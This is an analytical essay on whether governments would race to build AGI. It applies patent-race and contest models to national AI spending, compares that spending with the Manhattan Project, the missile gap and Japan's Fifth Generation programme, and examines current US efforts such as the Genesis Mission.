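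Loury found that the firms spend more than would be best for society. Each firm counts the entire prize as its gain, although part of it comes at the expense of a rival that would have made the same discovery a little later. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980) changed one assumption, so that firms pay year by year until one of them wins. The firms still overspend, but an additional competitor makes each of them spend more, whereas in Loury's model it makes each spend less. States generally fund research through annual budgets and can respond to a new rival, so they look more like the firms in Lee and Wilde's model.

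A head start can end the race. Suppose the leader needs one more year to finish and its rival needs three, each year costs both the same, and the prize is easily worth another year's expense to the leader. The rival can see that the leader will finish, so it should stop now rather than waste more money. Once it has stopped, the leader no longer needs to hurry. Christopher Harris and John Vickers worked out the general version of this reasoning in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985). Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole had shown in 1983 that even a very small lead can end the race if each firm sees the other's progress immediately. They also showed that the follower may stay in if information arrives late or if the follower has a chance to leapfrog the leader. In a later model by Harris and Vickers, where progress depends partly on luck, both firms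 keep going. The leader tries harder than the follower, and both try hardest when they are close together.

Rivals learn about each other's AI progress late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models AI firms that can agree to slow down, includes a delay between building a system and releasing it. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its competitor can respond. A government that sees only its rival's released systems has little reason to give up, and some reason to spend more in case the gap is larger than it appears.

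Uncertainty about the technology itself can have the opposite effect. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, discusses a model by Helen Weeds in which two firms don't know how much a discovery will be worth. If the uncertainty is large enough, both may wait for it to shrink, even though the other might go first. A finance ministry that is unsure whether AGI is feasible would have the same reason to delay.

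### Where states differ from firms

A firm that loses a patent race can close its laboratory and move to another business, having lost only the money it spent. Tan stresses that a state could lose much more, and he assumes that coming second in AGI is worth approximately nothing, but Abraham and colleagues give second place a positive payoff. This difference matters a great deal in the contest model because *V* depends on how much worse second place is than first.

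Having more to lose wouldn't necessarily keep a state in the race if it were far behind. If it has no chance of winning, spending more on the race won't help. It would do better to spend the money on copying the leader, allying with it, seeking an agreement or trying to stop it. In Harris and Vickers's model, the follower has none of these alternatives and quits.

A government can also use taxes to keep a failing project going for years, whereas shareholders usually abandon one that no longer looks profitable. No patent would stop a state from finishing the same research six months after its rival. Overspending in a patent race at least gets the public the invention sooner, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, unlike the older models, the research creates a danger of disaster for everybody.

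### Comparing the answer with real budgets

A trillion dollars over a whole race is not an absurd amount for the United States. Over a five-year race, that would be $200 billion a year, or about 0.7 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, puts the Manhattan Project at 0.4 per cent of GDP in its most expensive year. NASA's budget reached about 0.8 per cent during the Apollo programme.

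Private companies already spend more than that. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) that the four companies' planned capital spending was 77 per cent above the previous year's $410 billion. The $725 billion is a little over 2 per cent of US GDP. It includes some investment abroad and some unrelated to AI, but excludes every other company's spending.

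| | Share of US GDP | Equivalent in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| Contest model, both convinced, over five years | 0.7% | $200 billion |
| Apollo programme, peak year | 0.8% | $244 billion |
| Capital spending planned by four companies, 2026 | just over 2% | $725 billion |

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) uses a different method to estimate how much spending a belief about AI would justify. He begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP because of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that sum comes to more than 5 per cent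 of GDP a year.

Jones was calculating how much to spend on making AI safer. His figure is the most it would be worth paying to remove a danger completely. A state in a race gets less for its money because its rival's spending cancels much of the effect, which is why the contest model leads to *V*/4 rather than *V*. A government that used his arithmetic to justify an AI race would also have to explain why the same arithmetic did not justify spending at least as much on safety.

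### What a national project could buy

Berg and Ho estimated how much computing power an American national project could assemble. They assumed the government would start the project, pool private AI resources, and spend at about the rate of the Apollo program. With $244 billion a year for three years, the project could buy enough hardware for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations. A second estimate, based on sales trends at the chip designer Nvidia, came to about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup>.

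Their main estimate was 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. They judged this to be roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. Pooling the computers that companies already had would account for about one of those years, because the combined stock was four or five times as large as the biggest single project's.

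The July 2025 estimate used $244 billion a year to represent an extraordinary national effort. Four companies have since planned to invest a combined total of about three times that much in 2026. To stand out by spending alone, a government would have to spend on a wartime scale.

Berg and Ho acknowledge several reasons why they may have been too optimistic. A war over Taiwan might persuade Washington to begin such a project, but it could also cut off the supply of chips. They also ignored the price rises that a surge in demand would cause.

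### What money cannot quickly buy

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. In Wiblin and Harris's interview, Shulman observes that both companies could expand faster than they do, but a factory is a bad investment if the customers don't come. TSMC has outlived many chipmakers that went bankrupt after building too much in a boom. In 2022 it had revenue of about $70 billion and owned plant and equipment worth about $100 billion.

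A state could deal with this by promising to buy the chips whether or not anyone else wants them. The new factories would still take years to build, and until they opened, two governments with larger budgets would mostly bid up the price of the same chips. In the contest model, each side's share of the chips would then equal its share of the spending, and the extra money would go to the manufacturers.

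Electricity supply is similarly slow to expand. The largest training run that Berg and Ho consider needs 27 million chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, and 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Power stations of more than 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. Berg and Ho nevertheless doubt that power would delay a national project, because American companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The project could take over that capacity for about $8 billion, a small sum compared with the cost of the chips, though other customers would then have to wait for their electricity.

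Skilled people are harder to requisition. A government can hire researchers away from companies, but the country gains little if they were already doing the same work, and training new ones takes many years. More staff also can't remove every delay, because developers normally run a series of smaller experiments before they risk a very large training run, and each must finish before the next can begin. Berg and Ho suggest that this partly explains why GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, took longer and needed more human effort than expected.

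### What only a state can add

Governments have legal powers that no company can buy. Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can require suppliers to fill its orders before anyone else's. It invoked the act more than 100 times during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the Manhattan Project had a similar priority rating for its orders. A government could also order competing firms to pool their computers. The firms would be unlikely to do this voluntarily, and competition law might forbid it if they tried.

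Protection from foreign intelligence services may be more important. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory, and it makes security a main purpose of government involvement. Outsiders can't check this claim, but the contest model shows what would follow if it were true. Suppose B's spies copy half of what A's spending achieves. A's chance of winning is then *x*/(1.5*x* + *y*), which can't exceed two thirds even if A spends without limit and B spends nothing. A state in that position should pay for guards and secure computers before it buys more chips.

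Better security will probably slow research, because it keeps researchers from talking freely to colleagues at other laboratories or abroad. Whether the added security is worth the delay depends on how much information is leaking.

### How governments might react once convinced

Governments often give up the benefits of a technology to please voters or avoid a small risk, and they might do the same with AI. Shulman considers this objection in Wiblin and Harris's interview by comparing nuclear power with nuclear weapons. Many countries abandoned nuclear power or regulated it until it could not compete. Their electricity became more expensive and their air dirtier as a result, but a lack of reactors did not decide the Cold War. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and every major power either built them or relied on an ally that had.

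Shulman expects advanced AI to be similar to nuclear weapons in military importance and to bring far greater economic benefits than nuclear power did. A country that held back alone would see others grow richer and stronger, and he thinks military pressure is the strongest reason it would not hold back for long. He thinks a significant slowdown is possible if the great powers agree to one, but this would take far more cooperation than was needed to hold back nuclear power or genetically modified crops, which any country can restrict by itself.

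His comparison also suggests that some states would not spend heavily. Most of America's allies never built nuclear weapons, because American protection was cheaper. If the same happened with AI, the leading powers would do most of the spending, and their allies would contribute money, sites or chipmaking machines in return for a share of the benefits and some assurance about how the leader would use its power.

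States might become convinced suddenly. In the second part of the interview, which 80,000 Hours published in July 2024, Shulman says that political momentum for safety measures would be much greater once there was clear evidence of spectacular capabilities. The same evidence could also create support for racing. *The Project*, a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicts that officials in Washington will become frightened in about 2026 or 2027 and begin asking whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI.

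Hiroshima showed governments beyond dispute what a nuclear weapon could do, and they may never have evidence that clear about AI. An AI lead would appear first in test scores, company revenues and intelligence reports, which officials could interpret in several ways. If a state's credence rises gradually from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, its spending also rises gradually in the contest model. A crash programme requires either a sudden change of belief or a political system in which leaders ignore small probabilities until they panic.

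### If private money already does the job

High stakes do not by themselves require a government project. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, accepts as plausible that huge investment will produce AGI and that AGI will be essential to military competition, but argues that the state need not take over the research. Electricity, aerospace and the Internet all became vital to national defence, and private companies did much of the work. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the annual *Economic Report of the President*, similarly describes the administration's role as speeding up innovation and infrastructure and removing regulations.

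A reader responding to *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* pointed out that the earlier industries had no single difficult step that a government could seize or watch, whereas AI has enormous training clusters, much as nuclear weapons have uranium enrichment. This makes government control of AI easier but not necessary, since a state that can watch a few dozen large sites may be able to get what it wants through inspections and contracts.

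The contest model supports the objection up to a point. If private and public dollars count equally, a government only needs to make up the difference between what its companies spend and what it would have spent without them. At the 2026 rate, the four American companies would invest about $3.6 trillion in five years, well above the $1 trillion in the illustration, so Washington would have no reason to add anything. If a rival with the same $4 trillion stake expected the Americans to spend that much, it would do best to spend less than $0.2 trillion.

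But a dollar of private investment does less to help the country win than a dollar of government spending. The companies build data centres mainly to serve paying customers, duplicate one another's research, and have no commercial reason to guard against a foreign army. If only a quarter of their investment helped the country win, it would be worth about $0.9 trillion, and the government would make up the remaining $0.1 trillion. That would be a large public programme, though much smaller than the private investment.

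Low public spending is therefore an unreliable sign of what a government believes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that no race was under way, citing low government investment in frontier AI, the movement of researchers between countries and the free release of many leading models. In the contest model, a government that spends $10 billion has a stake of only $40 billion, as if it saw a 0.1 per cent chance of a $40 trillion loss. But a completely convinced government might also spend $10 billion if it thought its companies were already doing enough.

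## What did states do when they thought a rival was close to a breakthrough?

Governments have feared a rival's breakthrough before, and historians can now compare those fears with what the rival was doing. The United States built an atomic bomb because it feared a German one, built hundreds of missiles after a scare about Soviet ones, and funded research into intelligent computers after Japan announced that it would build them. Germany and the Soviet Union did much less about a possible American bomb while the United States was building it.

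### The German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists, including Werner Heisenberg. That was most of the evidence for a German atomic bomb, but it worried émigré scientists, including Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard in America and Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch in Britain. Their fears helped to start the Allied work on a bomb.

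In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory at the University of Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping fission bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. He assumed that the Germans were as clever as his own team and might have started earlier, and his warning also strengthened his case for speeding up the American project. That year the United States moved from research to building production plants. It eventually spent about $2 billion on the project, or around $30 billion in today's money, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025).

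Germany made the opposite decision in the same year. German officials judged that a bomb would take an immense industrial effort and come too late to affect the war, as Mark Walker describes in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989). By the end of 1942, they had decided that such a project was unlikely to succeed, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. Small-scale reactor research continued. The officials were right about the effort required but wrong to think that nobody else would build a bomb in time.

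Compton and the Germans knew much the same physics but had little information about what the other side was doing. Compton expected the Germans to see the same opportunity he did, while the Germans expected their enemy to run into the obstacles they had identified.

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that Germany had no serious bomb programme. It had a source inside a German scientific publishing house and could follow Heisenberg's movements. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, told the British in January 1944 that he agreed a German weapon was unlikely, but he refused to treat the question as closed. Failing to find a secret programme did not prove there wasn't one, and nobody had explained away reports that Germany had enough raw material and had shown an early interest in the problem.

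The Alsos mission, a team of Allied scientists and intelligence officers, followed the advancing armies into Europe to find out how close Germany was to a bomb. It seized papers, materials and eventually the German scientists. In November 1944, its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from documents found in Strasbourg that Germany had no bomb and was far behind even in reactor research. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* reprints a passage, written years later, in which he called this evidence "irrefutable". He had been less sure at the time, and Groves was not fully convinced until the Allies had captured the remaining people and material in the spring of 1945.

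Work on the bomb continued anyway. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, was the only scientist who left once he understood that there was no race with Germany. In the contest model, a government that becomes much less worried about its rival should cut its spending sharply. But by late 1944 the Americans had already built most of their huge plants, so stopping would have saved little and wasted much of that investment. The bomb might also be used against Japan, which was still at war. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, had told President Roosevelt in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if Japan became the target. The bomb's purpose changed gradually from deterrence to first use, without any single decision to change it.

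### Moscow before and after Hiroshima

Soviet leaders knew more about the American project than the Americans knew about the German one. Spies supplied them with British and American secrets from 1941. In 1942 the physicist Georgii Flerov wrote to Stalin that leading American researchers had stopped publishing on fission, which suggested that their work had become secret. The Soviet government set up a laboratory under Igor Kurchatov in 1943, but a year later it employed only a few dozen scientists. David Holloway concludes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the standard history, that Stalin did not grasp the bomb's importance until the Americans used it.

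Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put the Soviet atomic project under a special committee headed by his security chief, Lavrenti Beria. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a broad front and not to bother with small-scale efforts. Holloway cites a 1950 CIA estimate that the project employed between 330,000 and 460,000 people, most of them in uranium mining. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, ending a four-year American monopoly.

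Hiroshima was only one cause of this change. The war ended in the same month, which freed labour and factories that the Soviet Union had needed to survive, and Germany was no longer the enemy that mattered most. Beria had also suspected that some of the intelligence reports were disinformation meant to lure the country into a ruinous expense, and the bombing removed that doubt. Even Heisenberg, an expert in the subject, at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima when he heard it in the English country house where he was interned with other German physicists.

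### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced the successful flight of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The first two Sputnik satellites followed that autumn. An internal CIA history (1975) traces the "missile gap" controversy to a special estimate later in 1957, in which American analysts judged that the Soviet missile programme had an extremely high priority and might already be a crash effort.

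The Soviet missile was real, but nobody in Washington knew how many more would follow. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study by the former CIA analysts Bird and Bird, explains that the missile gap came from comparing the missiles the United States planned to build with a forecast of what the Soviet Union might build. Foreigners could not visit most of the Soviet Union, so there was little evidence to check the boasts of its leader, Nikita Khrushchev. By the 1960 election, the American press was reporting that the Soviet Union had hundreds of operational launchers, and John F. Kennedy was blaming the government for the gap, according to *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, an intelligence official's memoir.

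U-2 spy planes and then Corona satellites supplied the missing photographs. On 6 September 1961, an official memorandum, now in the collection of the State Department's Office of the Historian, warned that the current estimate of Soviet long-range missiles was probably too high. The intelligence agencies cut the estimate later that month in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

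| Operational Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-to-late 1961 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before September 1961 | 50–100 | – |
| Revised estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 (forecast for mid-year) |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 (forecast for mid-year) |
| Later estimate | – | 105–120 (on 1 October) |

Later accounts usually put the true figure in 1961 at only about four. The Soviet Union had decided to deploy very few of its cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better model. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, rejected the lower numbers. The last row comes from a 1963 assessment in the same Office of the Historian collection, which suggests that the Air Force forecast was about double the actual number and the majority forecast was close.

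Much of the American response was already under way when US intelligence corrected its overestimate of Soviet missiles. Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic attack programmes that received their first funding, or were funded faster, after the Soviet successes of 1957. Kennedy sped up the land-based Minuteman and submarine-launched Polaris missiles in March 1961, and his government kept building them after the correction. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines.

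Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary throughout the missile build-up, defended it in a speech in September 1967. He said that the Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many, so he had expanded the US arsenal as a precaution. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, the United States would not have needed so many missiles. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) attributes much of the arsenal's size to bargaining with the Air Force and Congress. McNamara was partly right, though, because satellites could photograph launchers but could not show what Soviet leaders intended to build. Even the analysts who reduced the 1961 estimate of Soviet missiles still thought Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers within a few years.

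### Japan's Fifth Generation

In the autumn of 1981 Japan announced a ten-year project to build computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. It called them the fifth generation, after four earlier generations of hardware, and began work in 1982. This is the closest precedent for an AI race between states, because other states feared that Japan would achieve machine intelligence first. An online retrospective, *The Billion-Dollar Gamble That Spooked the West*, puts Japan's commitment at more than ¥57 billion, a few hundred million dollars at the time, and describes Britain's Alvey programme, Europe's ESPRIT and larger American military research budgets as responses.

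Foreign governments could judge Japan's prospects by its announcement and its record in other industries. Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in memory chips within a decade. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, feared the same would happen in AI. In September 1982 he proposed a six-year programme costing up to $730 million, and gave competition from Japan as the reason for it.

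Kahn's director, Robert Cooper, did not regard the Japanese project as a major threat. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, reports that Cooper thought Japan was mainly after machine translation and doubted its technical approach. But he saw that the project gave him "a potent political lever" for getting money. Kahn had his own reasons for wanting a larger budget. He believed that cuts in the 1970s had left good researchers idle, and that several areas of computing were ready for rapid progress.

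DARPA could change the rival it named without much effect on the research. Kahn's draft of May 1983 replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the outside threat. The summary of the final plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), argues from military needs and recent technical advances and does not mention Japan. Congress was more worried about Japan. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck had warned in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* that Japan was about to take over a technology invented in America. Many computer scientists dismissed Feigenbaum as an alarmist, but legislators welcomed his testimony. Roland and Shiman conclude that the threat from Japan did more than any other argument to sell the programme in Congress, although Kahn and Cooper had less faith in it than in their other arguments.

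DARPA asked for $50 million in the first year, $95 million in the second and $150 million in the third, and expected to spend about $600 million over five years. To show what the money would buy, it promised a robot vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help run a naval battle. The vehicle was to cross 50 kilometres of country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, choosing its own route. DARPA calculated that the vehicle would need an expert system (a program that imitates a specialist by applying rules) with about 6,500 rules, running at 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and ran at 50 to 100 a second.

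Some advisers doubted the field was ready. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computer, feared the programme would waste a generation of bright young scientists on problems they could not yet solve. Robert Everett, another veteran of large computing projects, thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than faster machines.

The United States spent about $1 billion on the programme between 1983 and 1993, on top of its existing computing research. Roland and Shiman judge that it never achieved machine intelligence. Work on vision and general-purpose expert systems disappointed, and DARPA cancelled the robot vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Speech recognition met or exceeded its targets. The historians also repeat a claim that logistics software called DART was useful enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything the programme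 had spent on AI.

Japan did not get its reasoning computers either. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the project had veered away from AI, although American experts who saw its latest machine were still impressed by the engineering. The American lead in AI and software grew during the decade. Strategic Computing may have helped, but so did chipmakers, software companies and other government programmes, and Japan would probably have failed to take the lead even without Strategic Computing.

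Britain's Alvey programme had about £350 million over five years, including £200 million from the government. The first phase of ESPRIT had about 1.5 billion European currency units, half from the European Community and half from companies. European officials and firms had started discussing ESPRIT before Japan unveiled its project, so it was only partly a reaction to Japan. Both programmes covered much more than AI, including chips, software and office systems.

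None of these governments spent as if it expected superhuman machines. In the contest model with equal stakes, a state that spends $1 billion has about $4 billion at stake. That is a plausible value for an important industry but a tiny one for a decisive strategic advantage. The episode is good evidence of how a government promotes an AI programme, but much weaker evidence of how it would act if it feared for its survival.

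### The cost of exaggerating a threat

The United States overestimated its rival in all three cases. Secrecy explains much of the error about Germany and the Soviet Union, but not about Japan, which presented its plans at an international conference. People who wanted money for their own work also helped to spread the alarm, though they were right about some things. Kahn's case for funding computer science was strong whatever Japan did, and the atomic bomb proved as powerful as Compton expected.

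The contest model can give a rough idea of what an exaggerated estimate costs. A state with $4 trillion at stake, whose rival will spend $0.16 trillion, does best to spend $0.64 trillion. If its intelligence service reports four times the rival's true spending, roughly the factor by which American agencies cut their launcher estimate in September 1961, it will spend $0.96 trillion instead. The extra $0.32 trillion raises its chance of winning from 80 to 86 per cent, so its expected gain falls by only about $0.09 trillion.

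An exaggeration of this size does the first state little harm if the rival does not react. The main danger is that the rival takes the extra spending as a sign of how high the stakes are. If it comes to value the prize as highly as the first state does, the first state loses more than half of its expected gain. Something like this may have happened with missiles. The Soviet Union expanded its missile force rapidly in the 1960s and had more ICBMs than the United States by about 1970. It had wanted a large force anyway, so the American build-up was at most one cause of the expansion.

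Underestimating a rival can be worse than overestimating one. In 1943 a committee of physicists convened by the Japanese navy concluded that even the United States could probably not build an atomic bomb during the war. A better forecast might have affected Japan's decision to keep fighting, though Japan lacked the uranium and industry to build its own bomb. Germany surrendered before the American bomb was ready. The Soviet Union caught up in four years without being attacked, though Stalin could not have known in 1945 that he would have that long.

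### Programmes that outlived their reason

Each American programme continued after its first justification had weakened. The Manhattan Project's target changed, and the missile programme became insurance against a future build-up. Strategic Computing's goal changed from thinking machines to "high performance computing". The historians Roland and Shiman describe how money kept going into the old budget line as the original programme disappeared from view. The General Accounting Office noticed the switch in 1993, but Congress never demanded an explanation. Roland and Shiman recommend that Congress order a review at the end of any project on this scale.

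It is harder to say whether carrying on was a mistake. Research meant to beat Japan could still be worth finishing for another reason, such as helping an army load its ships. But the money might have supported other work. Strategic Computing largely left out computer networking until the late 1980s, even though Kahn had made his name in it. In his review, *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, the computer scientist Jonathan Bowen notes that Tim Berners-Lee was developing the World Wide Web with almost no money while the programme spent huge sums on AI. Nobody could have known this in 1983, and more money might not have brought the web sooner.

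Therefore, if a government starts an AI programme because it fears a rival, laboratories, suppliers and politicians will probably find other reasons to keep it. Evidence that the rival is less advanced than feared may slow the next programme more than the current one.

### Demonstrations and proof

The bombing of Hiroshima persuaded Stalin to make an atomic bomb a priority, which years of secret reports had not done. The United States, however, started the Manhattan Project on the basis of theory and small experiments, without any demonstration by Germany. It did so because it was at war. Roosevelt's government was already spending enormous sums to defeat an enemy it thought capable of anything, and it trusted its scientists to tell it what was possible. A state at peace, with sceptical advisers and a finance ministry guarding the budget, would probably need more evidence.

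A genuine demonstration can also mislead. The Soviet missile test of 1957 showed that one missile could fly, and Americans took it as a sign that hundreds were coming. An impressive AI system could mislead in the same way. It might show that a rival's laboratory could automate a difficult piece of research, but not whether the rival had enough chips to run the system at scale or whether its army could use the results.

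Evidence that a rival is *not* close to a breakthrough has been slower to arrive and harder to believe than evidence that it is. The Alsos mission had to follow an invading army to get it. In September 1961, even though satellites were already in use, analysts claimed good coverage of only a little more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and they could not rule out a few undetected sites. When the reassuring evidence came, it affected later budgets more than the weapons already on order. Bird and Bird credit it with providing a new basis for defence procurement in 1962 and 1963, and with exposing Khrushchev's bluff during the Berlin crisis.

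### How far the comparison goes

We can't estimate from these five cases how often states exaggerate a threat, or what share of demonstrations lead to a crash programme. The cases are included because they are famous, which makes them unusual. Officials must often have dismissed a rumour about a foreign project and been right, leaving little for historians to write about. The cases also influenced one another. Americans who panicked about Soviet missiles remembered Pearl Harbor and the end of their atomic monopoly, and the same Pentagon that had bought the missiles later funded Strategic Computing.

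The right comparison also depends on how AI develops. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that the argument for racing to superintelligence holds only if superintelligence resembles the atomic bomb, a single development that suddenly changes the balance of power. If military capability improves gradually, other states can develop their own systems and keep up. Governments might then face something more like the missile gap, with years of disputed estimates and no demonstration like Hiroshima to settle them.

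Earlier technologies such as the atomic bomb could not improve themselves. The Soviet Union could risk waiting for proof because a four-year delay put it only about four years behind. If AI made research ten times as fast, a rival that waited four years after the leader switched on its automated researchers would be forty years of ordinary progress behind. A government that believed this would have reason to act on much weaker evidence than Stalin demanded, and would therefore be more likely to start a race in response to a false alarm.

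## Are governments now acting as if they believed it?

A government that expected superhuman AI soon, and feared that a rival would get it first, might spend very large public sums on it, make building AGI an official aim, impose secrecy or state control on laboratories, and give up something valuable for the sake of a lead. Subsidies for chip factories and talk of leadership are weak evidence of such beliefs, because a government interested only in new industries might do the same.

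Money is the easiest of these to measure. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of US GDP in its most expensive year, and few governments would spend on that scale just to make science a little faster. Low spending is weaker evidence, because a convinced government may think its companies are already spending enough. Secrecy can also be evidence. In 1942 Flerov inferred that the US had a bomb project because American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. But an AI company that stops publishing may only be hiding its methods from competitors.

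Each sign that a government is convinced should change an observer's mind only to the extent that convinced governments are more likely to show it than others. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a government is convinced, and that government then restricts chip exports. If convinced governments are three times as likely as others to do this, the observer should raise the estimate to 25 per cent.

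### American money, public and private

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). It wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give the industry its highest priority rating for supplies. The closest thing to its proposal is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. His order compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project.

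Its budget is much smaller. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Even if they spent it all in one year, it would be about 0.016 per cent of GDP, or one twenty-fifth of the Manhattan Project's peak share. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and similar help. The four large technology companies' planned capital spending for 2026 is about 145 times the federal commitment.

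Congress has been less enthusiastic than the White House. Both chambers rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft in November 2026 capped funding for Genesis work in three of the department's offices at about $467.8 million. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop that lack of money was limiting its impact. Legislators may doubt that the race is real or think that private investment is enough. The rejected request also covered quantum computing, so the votes were not only about AI.

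The awards look like ordinary research grants. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) reports that twelve of the larger ones share $159 million, about $13 million each. They include a computer model of a fusion device, a search for ways to extract rare-earth elements, and an automated assistant for a machine that separates rare isotopes.

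Some of the money may not be new. The administration has ended or frozen thousands of other research grants. *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* (Riddle, 2026) describes a Yale biologist, Farren Isaacs, who lost the chance to renew one grant in January and later won Genesis funding to design genomes with AI. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) says Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission. A government in a research race might well move money from other sciences to AI, but it would have little reason to let total research funding fall.

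Genesis is only part of what Washington spends. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, about 0.04 per cent of GDP. Most of that is for drones and other vehicles, not machine researchers. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in grants for chip factories. A 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers at once, which helps them build data centres but appears in the accounts as lost revenue, not AI spending. None of these measures brings public spending close to the scale of a wartime project.

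### What American officials say they want

The administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Its title and its references to unchallenged technological dominance suggest that the government believes in the race, but its policies are more conventional, and it does not make AGI a national goal. The plan directs agencies to remove regulations, speed up permits for data centres and power lines, train workers, encourage businesses to adopt AI and help allies buy American technology. It also encourages developers to release open-weight models, which anyone in China can download.

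The aim of Genesis is closer to the argument about machine researchers, since officials want to double the productivity and impact of American research and development. Gil calls the mission "a decade-long endeavor", and doubling over ten years requires growth of about 7 per cent a year. That would be remarkable for a science ministry, but it is far below the tenfold speed-up that would turn a six-month lead into a five-year one.

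A few of the projects are relevant to the feedback loops through which AI might improve AI. One, led by the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory, aims to cut the time needed for parts of chip design from months to minutes. Another, at Argonne National Laboratory, uses AI to write and check software for supercomputers. But Fermilab's chips are for extreme cold and intense radiation, and Argonne's software is for scientific computing, so neither project is mainly meant to produce a better AI researcher.

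Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that AI could speed up science and so benefit knowledge, industry and the quality of life. He compared the programme with the postwar expansion of American research that Vannevar Bush planned. Patrick McCray, a historian of science, told Riddle that the comparison is inexact. President Roosevelt had asked Bush how science could fight disease, whereas McCray finds that the Trump administration puts much more emphasis on getting ahead. That emphasis is consistent with both a race for superhuman AI and ordinary industrial rivalry.

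The label "Super Intelligence" is not evidence that a project aims at superhuman AI. Since Trump's September order, the Department of Energy has used it even for software that runs microscopes and power grids. A foreign analyst who searched American documents for "super intelligence" would find hundreds of projects and could badly misjudge their purpose.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Its purpose, as quoted in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), is "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Here too "Super Intelligence" means AI in general. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group, and his vice chairs are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the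 director of the federal personnel office.

The Super Intelligence Force is a committee of officials who already have other jobs. By early December 2026, the White House had disclosed no budget for it and announced no plan for it to build anything. Stalin also gave his atomic project to a committee under his security chief, but that committee soon controlled a workforce of hundreds of thousands.

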